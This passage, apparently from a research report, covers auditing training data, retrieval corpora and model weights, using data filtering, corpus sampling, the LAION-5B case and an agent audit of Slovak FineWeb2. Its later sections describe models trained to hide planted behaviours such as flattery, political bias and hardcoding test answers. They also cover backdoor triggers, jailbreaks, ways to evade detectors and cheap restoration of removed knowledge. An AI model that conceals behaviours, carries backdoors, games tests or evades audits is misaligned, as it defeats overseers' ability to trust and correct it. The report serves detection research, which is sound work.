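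On the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general benchmarks did not noticeably drop.

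The filtered models then resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text is a better test of whether knowledge is absent than fine-tuning it on the removed subject, which could teach the subject afresh. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models didn't improve, but a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of unwanted material, quickly regained its scores. The unrelated text is very unlikely to have taught it the biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in its weights.

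This is about the best evidence currently available that something is absent from a model's weights, but most of it comes from searching the training corpus, so it has the weaknesses of that search. The first stage looks up keywords and could miss a document that discusses the subject in unlisted words or in another language. The method also needs the complete training data, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. It seems to suit facts better than tendencies, since models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents.

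Removing the documents doesn't always remove the ability, either. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones still improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%). Presumably the filtered models had learned something from other proteins that also holds for viral ones. A language model might similarly work out a missing fact from related facts.

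The claim also covers only the exact weights the auditor examined, and anyone who can download the weights can change them. In the protein models, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance with at most about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. Getting the data may be harder, since the documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost over $200,000 to produce.

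### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

Retrieval can undo the effect of filtering training data without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

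Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

Even if an auditor has excellent evidence that a fact is absent from the weights, a RAG system can still state it if one document in the retrieval corpus contains it. Supporting a claim that the system can't state a fact therefore requires searching both the training data and the retrieval corpus. The developer can search the training data once, but the operator has to search the retrieval corpus again whenever the documents change. If the system can search the open web, searching everything it could retrieve is impossible in practice.

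For models that a company runs on its own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a database that the system consults only for trusted users. The operator could then list the sensitive documents, search them and log who retrieved them, none of which is possible for knowledge in weights. This arrangement depends on the filter having kept the sensitive knowledge out of the training data, because the database's access rules don't affect anything the model learned in training.

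## Searching a corpus for problems nobody has named in advance

An exact search finds only what somebody thought to search for. An auditor who has never heard of a spam network, or doesn't know that someone planted a false page about a drug, has no string to type in. The auditor can instead read a random sample, run a classifier over every document, or have an AI agent explore the corpus and write a test for each problem it finds. These methods differ enormously in cost and in the kinds of problem they are likely to find.

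### How much an auditor has to read

Random sampling works without any idea of what is wrong. Suppose a share p of the documents is bad and the auditor reads n documents at random. As in the earlier example with 10,000 documents, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad document, that has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

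The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Share of documents that are bad | Documents to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 working years |

Reviewers can find common problems by reading a small random sample. Someone who reads sixty randomly chosen documents will probably see a problem that affects 5% of the corpus, whether the corpus has a million documents or ten billion.

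A single poisoned page in a retrieval corpus can determine an answer, so an operator may care about five documents in a billion. The 3/p approximation gives a sample of 600 million here, which is too high because it allows the auditor to draw the same document twice. If the auditor instead reads a random fraction f of the corpus without repeats, the chance of missing any one poisoned document is 1 − f, and the chance of missing all five is (1 − f)^5. That chance falls to 5% when f ≈ 0.45. The auditor must therefore read about 450 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, which would take one person about 3,750 years. A 95% chance of finding all five requires reading 99% of the corpus.

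These figures assume that readers recognise every bad document they read. In a 600-document test in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), human reviewers flagged fluent poisoned documents somewhat more often than ordinary ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). If readers recognise only half of the bad documents they read, the auditor in the example has to read 90% of the corpus instead of 45%.

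An auditor can improve the odds of finding problems by sampling where they are likely to be concentrated, such as pages whose language an automatic tool could not identify with confidence. If one document in 20 is bad in that part of the corpus, a sample of 60 documents is again enough. But a clean sample from that part is no evidence about the rest.

### When the sample is too large to read

A bigger sample gives a better estimate, but someone still has to review it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from the web for research on image models. They took a random 0.1% sample, which was still 12.8 million items, and used software to narrow it down. One program extracted text visible in the images, and another flagged names, card numbers and other personal details. The researchers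 then examined flagged items by hand.

Hong and colleagues' count of résumés shows why they had to check images by hand. A keyword search flagged 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Only 805 of these were legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers then searched for each applicant online and kept a document only if at least three details matched, which left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such images in the whole collection, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, since the keyword search missed some résumés. The sample also contained passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes.

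Such a sample can be used to estimate the size of a problem, but it doesn't locate every instance. Someone who wanted to remove the estimated 168,000 résumés would know where to find only 168 of them.

Running software on every item avoids this difficulty, but at this scale even a good detector misses many cases. CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the whole collection so that the download program could blur faces. In their own test, the detector found 90.5% of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real human faces in at least 100 million images.

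### Why most flags for a rare problem are false

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 bad ones, and a classifier finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the good documents. It would produce 950 correct flags and about a million false ones. About one flag in a thousand would be correct, and one person would need more than eight years to read all the flagged documents.

This is still about a thousand times better than reading at random, because only one document in a million is bad. But for half the flagged documents to be bad, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one good document in a million. Running a second classifier with the same error rates on the flagged documents would nearly achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, leaving about 900 bad documents and 1,000 good ones. In practice, classifiers often make mistakes on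 the same odd documents, so the second would remove fewer of the good ones.

Even simple search patterns can produce mostly false matches. Elazar and colleagues searched their ten corpora for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, and estimated precision by checking 100 random matches by hand. All the phone number matches they checked were correct in S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, but only 7% were correct in LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions. Precision on one corpus is a poor guide to precision on another, so an auditor has to measure it for each corpus.

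Raising a classifier's threshold, the usual remedy for false flags, can increase the share of flags that are false. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Such texts are not a defect, but finding them poses the same statistical problem because they are rare in training corpora, making up 0.007% of documents in one of them. Deas and colleagues ran a standard classifier over twelve corpora and had three native speakers judge 1,054 of the texts it had picked from variants of a corpus called C4. The speakers found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of musicians, which presumably contain a high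 concentration of the words the classifier associates most strongly with the language.

A classifier also needs a definition of what to flag, which doesn't exist when nobody has named the problem. An operator can instead give a language model a loose instruction, such as to mark anything false, private or useless, but this gets expensive. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* estimates that classifying each of the 26.5 million documents in Slovak FineWeb2 once with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost $90,456 at the rate the researchers measured, or $12,309 at token prices alone.

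At the same rates, processing a billion documents would cost between $0.47 million and $3.4 million. The model would read only a 400-character snippet of each, probably less than a fifth of a typical document, and would miss anything further down. Reading whole documents would cost several times more, and the operator would have to pay again for each new crawl. Human readers paid $30 an hour would cost $500 million if they spent one minute on each document.

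### Having an agent write the tests

Counts can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, before anyone reads a document. Elazar and colleagues plotted the distribution of document lengths in each corpus and expected a smooth curve. In The Pile, nearly 1% of documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from a set of mathematics problems that someone had cut to that length. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but spikes in its curve led the researchers to clusters of pages made from one template, such as entries on a phone-lookup site that each cover a different number.

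The Slovak audit used an AI agent to do this kind of search on the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in more than a thousand languages. FineWeb2's developers built it with one automatic procedure and couldn't test each language, so they asked users to review the languages they care about. Slovak is a good candidate because there is too much text to read and Czech is similar enough to confuse the software that identifies languages.

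The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, had eleven tools and could inspect up to 300 documents per run. It could run unlimited counts on a table with one row of metadata for each of the 26,470,482 documents, but it had the text of only one document in 13. Its instructions were to find out how the corpus differs from its description. They didn't name any type of defect or mention Czech.

Each run followed roughly the same steps:

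1. The agent looked at overall statistics, such as which websites supply the most documents.
2. It formed a hypothesis and read documents that might support or contradict it.
3. It wrote a selector, a rule that picks out the affected documents, and counted how many documents in the whole corpus match.
4. It read a sample of the matches to estimate the rule's precision.
5. It saved the finding, with its evidence and the false matches it expected.

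In a pilot run, the agent used this procedure to correct itself. It had been collecting documents that three language identifiers all labelled as Czech. After reading some of them, it noticed that all three mislabel informal Slovak typed without accents as Czech, and it lowered its precision estimate to 50%.

The three main runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each. The agent read 197, 180 and 173 documents and reported seven distinct findings in total. A native Slovak speaker checked the findings by labelling documents from each one, mixed with documents from elsewhere in the corpus, without knowing where any came from. A document counted as defective if it wasn't in Slovak or was junk.

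| Finding | Share of corpus | Documents labelled | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting services | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Adult spam: meaningless strings of words | 0.39% | 19 | 84% |
| Adult spam: keyword lists | 0.36% | 12 | 83% |
| Machine-translated pages on "slo." sites | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| Adult spam: network of doorway pages | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
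| Czech text labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |

In a random control group of 25 documents, 8% were defective. The labels therefore support six of the seven findings, but not the one about "slo." sites, where the speaker found only one defective document in 14.

The content farm, which all three runs found, is by far the largest problem. It consists of 1,408,437 machine-generated documents on 2,851 sites. Its pages are long, so it supplies 12.3% of all the words in the corpus.

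FineWeb2's filters let the farm through because its pages passed every check. The text is fluent enough that the language identifier labels it Slovak with very high confidence, and no two pages are similar enough to count as duplicates. Stricter settings wouldn't have helped. When the researchers tried much tighter thresholds, 86.6% of the farm's pages still passed, compared with only 52.0% of the other documents.

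Once the agent has written a rule, applying it doesn't require a language model. One machine can run all seven rules over the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison with a classification pass, which costs $12,309 to $90,456. The rules are fast because they use only web addresses and other metadata, including language labels and profanity counts that others had already computed for every document. A rule about the text itself would need a much slower scan. Five of the seven rules can't run on FineWeb2's original release because it lacks some of the metadata.

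Tests that take little effort to run matter more for a retrieval corpus than for a training corpus, because the documents keep changing. The content farm was almost absent from the web crawls before 2022, grew to 38.7% of one crawl in 2023, and fell to 0.39% in the last one. An auditor who checked the corpus in 2021 would have had to repeat the test to catch the change.

### What the agent added and what it probably missed

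The researchers also tried simpler baselines, giving the same model 300 documents selected by a fixed rule, with no tools and no chance to explore. The best baseline used the documents with the lowest language-identification scores. It produced four selectors that the native speaker's labels supported, for $1.03. No agent run produced more than three, and each cost over twice as much.

Three of the four baselines also found the content farm. This is expected, because the farm makes up 5.32% of the corpus, so a random sample of 300 documents should contain about 16 of its pages. The agent mainly added exact counts for its findings across the whole corpus. The baselines saw only their 300 documents, so the researchers had to count the matches for their findings afterwards.

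The researchers didn't plant known defects, so they could measure precision but not recall, the share of the corpus's real problems that each method found. They also ran a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, once under the same conditions, for $8.17. It found exactly the same content farm and suggested four new problems, which no native speaker has checked. The largest covers 903,273 documents, about one in 30, and if it is real, all three earlier runs missed it.

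The precision figures are also uncertain, because they come from 255 labels assigned by one person. The content farm has only 19 labels, so its true defect rate could plausibly be between 51% and 88%.

When the concern is poisoning, the size of the findings matters more than their precision. The agent's smallest finding covers about 32,000 documents, and the smallest known baseline finding, a site full of adult tags, covers 1,717. Five planted pages on five different sites have no shared web address or template for a counting query to pick up. The instructions also excluded such pages by stating that "a single strange document is not a finding". That rule is sensible for cleaning training data, but an auditor of a retrieval corpus would have to change it and would then face the false-positive problem again.

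### Inspectable and inspected

Slovak FineWeb2 was public, and anyone who read 60 random documents from it had about a 95% chance of finding at least one from the content farm. Even if people can read any document in a corpus, it's possible that nobody has inspected it, and any inspection looks only for particular problems using a particular method. Elazar and colleagues note that when developers publish a very large corpus, they typically describe how they built it but don't document what it contains.

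The most serious example is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION published it in 2022, warned that it was uncurated, and argued that publishing it openly would allow "transparent investigation" of dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel) showed that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION had filtered the data before release, and 404 Media found public chats from 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the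 possibility that such images had got in.

Child-protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel's team compared the dataset with these, so nobody had to view the images. He then used classifiers and a similarity search to find candidates that were not in the databases. LAION later counted 2,236 suspect links, or about one in 2.6 million. By the 3/p rule, a random sample would have needed nearly eight million images for a 95% chance of including at least one suspect image.

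LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and spent eight months cleaning it. LAION (2024) describes 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to material known to its partner organisations, because many of the links are probably dead. It also uses the number to reject claims that there were many thousands, which goes too far because a fingerprint can only match an image that somebody has already found. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million fingerprints matched 18 links, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's 14 million matched 1,129. Thiel supplied only 3,114, but they matched 1,714 links. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, therefore matched only his fingerprints, and there is no way to tell how many more images are missing from all three sets of fingerprints.

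LAION seems to have allowed for this. Besides the matches, it removed about 65 million entries that contained suspicious keywords and that an automatic classifier had scored as very likely unsafe, or roughly 29,000 for every matched link. Such poor precision is acceptable when nobody has to read the flagged entries and the loss is only 1.1% of the collection, but a hospital couldn't delete 1% of its treatment protocols on the same reasoning.

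Cleaning LAION-5B did not fix the copies that people had already made. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. The Stanford report also recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. By September 2024, the company Runway had removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

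Before Thiel's report, Elazar and colleagues had analysed the captions in the English part of LAION-5B and found that about half were duplicates. This was a good way to audit the captions, but it couldn't have revealed what the images showed.

CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, has a similar history. Its curators released it in April 2023 and warned that it very likely contained sensitive data. By the time Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample two years later, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times. The delay also left the auditors with less evidence, because 21.4% of the links in their sample no longer worked. People who downloaded those images earlier may still have them, but a new auditor can't check them.

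Thiel and Hong et al. could do this work because the data was public. Outsiders can't examine a company's private retrieval corpus in the same way, so whether anyone inspects it depends on the company.

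## Searching model weights for hidden behaviour

An auditor can sample sixty documents from a corpus and check each one for problems by reading it, but sixty numbers sampled from a model's weights would reveal nothing, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together on a particular input. An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour therefore has to run the model and read its output, examine its internal state while it runs, or compare its weights with those of a trusted model.

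### What each tool returns

Systematic prompting needs only black-box access and returns ordinary text. The auditor can chat with the model, but developers can train a model to deny a behaviour in conversation, so some variants avoid the usual question-and-answer format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. Training a model to deny a behaviour mostly affects what it writes as an assistant, so the other formats may still reveal what it learned.

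Most white-box tools analyse activations. For every token, each layer of a language model computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use. People can't understand these numbers directly, so researchers have developed several ways to interpret them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

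The directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which researchers call features, form a large dictionary. Training keeps nearly all the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on at zero for any one activation, so each activation uses only a few features. A language model then labels each feature by reading the passages where that feature is strongest. The auditor gets a short list of labels, such as "regulatory frameworks".

Steering vectors change a model's activations. To make one, researchers take the average activation on one set of texts, such as honest answers, and subtract the average on a contrasting set, such as dishonest ones. They add this vector to the model's activations while it generates an answer. The auditor then compares the steered answer with the model's normal answer to the same question.

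An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to take an activation as input and answer questions about it. Its answers are easy to read, but they may be wrong, and an auditor has no simple way to check them against the activation.

An auditor can compute statistics on the weights without running the suspect model. If the auditor has a copy of the base model it was fine-tuned from, they can subtract a matrix W₀ in the base model from the same matrix W in the suspect model. The difference, ΔW = W − W₀, contains everything that fine-tuning changed in that matrix. A program can then rank the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on them.

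All these tools return clues. Someone still has to turn a clue into a hypothesis about the behaviour and test it, usually by prompting.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool helps. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion parameters), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

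Half the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations, which were chats where an assistant behaved that way, and the other half learned it from documents describing it. All the models then received either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour. In a blog post about the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

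The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

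| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, meaning they did not look inside the target model. With these tools, the agent gives a helper model a hint, the helper writes a varied set of prompts, and the agent receives all the prompts with the target's responses. The same techniques did not help on average when the agent had to write its own prompts.

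How well white-box tools worked depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against admissions, the tools reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. Activation oracles and one type of steering vector were the most useful of these tools, while SAEs helped little on any type of target.

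The training method mattered as much as the tool. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs when the training against admissions was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its average over all four equal-sized groups was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when it continues a raw document. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against admissions, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

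It is hard to infer from these success rates how far to trust an audit of a real model. A successful agent may have submitted nine wrong guesses along with the right one, and an auditor outside the experiment would have to investigate all ten. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the narrow fine-tuning used to plant these behaviours may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does when a behaviour emerges gradually. If so, the success rates overstate how often the agent would find behaviours that emerge in ordinary training, which are the ones that matter most.

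### Good clues that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained information that would identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the agent never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. With this version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the version with a helper reliably revealed.

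Tools also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. When the agent read summaries from Petri, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. The summaries helped it find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it had plain chat.

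Sometimes the agent found a useful clue but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was hardcoding the expected answers so that code would pass impossible tests. The SAE showed related features, about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The SAE did help with another model, one that expresses scepticism about AI regulation. It showed features about AI governance, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. An activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 without any access to the weights.

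The gap probably depends partly on the agent. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. Guessing the right hypothesis from an indirect clue seems to be a more fundamental difficulty, because the list of possible behaviours is open-ended.

### Translating activations by looking them up

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether SAEs and activation oracles find anything that one couldn't find by searching the kind of data used to train them. Their method, HARP, keeps that data in a searchable database. They ran about 3,900 ordinary documents through a model and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around its token. To interpret an unknown activation a, an AI agent works as follows:

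1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to a and reads their texts.
2. It looks for a common theme, such as music, and averages the matching activations into a direction u of length 1.
3. It removes this theme by computing a′ = a − (u·a)u, where u·a measures how much of a lies along u.
4. It searches again with a′ to find the next theme.

HARP gives the auditor a list of themes and the passages behind each one, so the result is easier to check than an oracle's sentence. It needs no training, but each question takes more computation because an agent has to work through it.

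Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on versions of Gemma 2 9B that hint at a secret word without stating it. On the 20 secret words, the activation oracle scored 80%, HARP 73% and an SAE 51%. A guess counted if it was the word or something closely related, such as "fire" for "flame". The oracle's lead contradicts the researchers' claim, in their summary, that HARP outperforms the other methods at finding secrets. HARP did lead on a simpler secret, whether the model assumed that the user was male or female, scoring 94% to the oracle's 91%.

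A single search of the database reached 73%, so retrieval seems to account for much of what an oracle provides. But a secret word is a much smaller target than AuditBench's behaviours, and HARP can't express concepts that don't correspond to simple directions in the activations. HARP also depends on what its corpus contains, and it did poorly on summaries of legislation until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to the database. An auditor who inspects a model this way therefore has to check what is missing from the database, as with any retrieval corpus.

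### Reading the data against reading the weights

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an auditing game, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model.

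Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

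This favours reading the data, but it comes from one model and one failed team, so the value of the data can't be separated from other possible differences between the teams, including access to the weights, time and skill. The content of the data also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on descriptive documents from this game, so its training data probably described the model's behaviour in plain words. In the subliminal-learning experiments, by contrast, lists of numbers transmitted a trait that nobody could find by reading them.

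*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the game with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Single agents solved the game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%.

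Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This gave the agent something specific to look for, which an auditor of a large corpus usually lacks. The agents' win rates may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test them.

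On this evidence, an auditor who can get both the data and the weights should use both. In practice, auditors often have only the weights, because anyone can download an open model's weights but few developers publish the data.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

AuditBench's behaviours appear in some fairly natural conversations. A backdoor appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor can chat with the model for years without seeing it.

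In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never recovered one, and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

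A much simpler method did better. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the candidate list and inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger works. The test therefore shows that a trigger can often be recognised once someone tries it, but finding it among all possible phrases is much harder.

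The search also failed in some tests. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so ranking the trigger first did not help identify it. In another test on a model of that size, the trigger ranked 345th. When the trigger was a concept instead of a fixed string, related words also activated the backdoor. A backdoor attached to one American politician activated on the names of two others in up to 97% of tests. A search over tokens also isn't designed to find one type of backdoor, which had no trigger phrase and activated in any discussion of a particular person.

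To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used the weights. They measured σ₁, the strength of the joint effect that small changes to the input and the weights have on the model's refusal mechanism, and computed

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with candidate c) / σ₁(prompt without it).

A real trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers but almost none of the planted ones. This is a good use of white-box access, since the two couldn't be told apart from behaviour alone.

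### Finding a trigger without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on each token, which avoids guessing inputs. The raw score for token k is the length of the vector ΔW x_k, averaged over several matrices, where x_k is the base model's internal representation of the token. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect one token, that token should have an unusually high score.

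The raw scores turn out to be nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in a few clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (score of k in the suspect − average score of k in clean models) / standard deviation of k's score in clean models.

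Across two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In one example, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor who has one word of the phrase can probably find the rest by testing.

This result calls for caution because it comes from one independent researcher, on models with fewer than a billion parameters and a single synthetic task about capital cities. Khilar also tested adversaries who adapted to the method. One reduced its success to 0 of 16. Another, who optimised directly against the statistic, reduced it to 0 of 2 without making the backdoor less effective. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work.

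Larger models may be harder to check from their weights alone. Khilar cites earlier work in which classifiers that look only at the weights separated poisoned from clean fine-tunes perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Khilar also writes that a method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, so detection currently seems less reliable without running the model.

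*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives a less one-sided picture. It uses the same backdoors in one newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to test methods that compare weights, activations or outputs. The best method estimated the weight change's effect on the model's final layer, then decoded the change into words. Its top ten words included one describing the planted behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. Computing that score requires knowing the word in advance, and Petrowitsch and colleagues say the score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice something like "whale" in the list and suspect that it mattered.

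They also tested two kinds of evasion. One defeated the comparisons of activations and outputs but left the weight comparison mostly unaffected, and the other did the reverse, so no single method resisted both. As controls, they trained models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. A method that searches the weights for triggers ranked the phrase just as high in these models, where it was harmless, because they had also learned to recognise it. A phrase found this way therefore can't be assumed to trigger hidden behaviour until someone shows that it changes what the model does.

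### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that better tools will not overcome these failures for some models, though they might for others.

Their theorems concern classifiers, which assign each input to a class, here −1 or 1. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier h that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company delivers a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into x′, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that

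h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

and a rejection becomes an approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions, which differ in what the auditor can see:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
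|---|---|---|
| Auditor's access | Can query the model on any input | Has the full weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers trained with random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden structure in random data, are hard to solve |

In the black-box case, the auditor can't find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. In the white-box case, the training data are genuine, so reading them doesn't help. Both results depend on assumptions that cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

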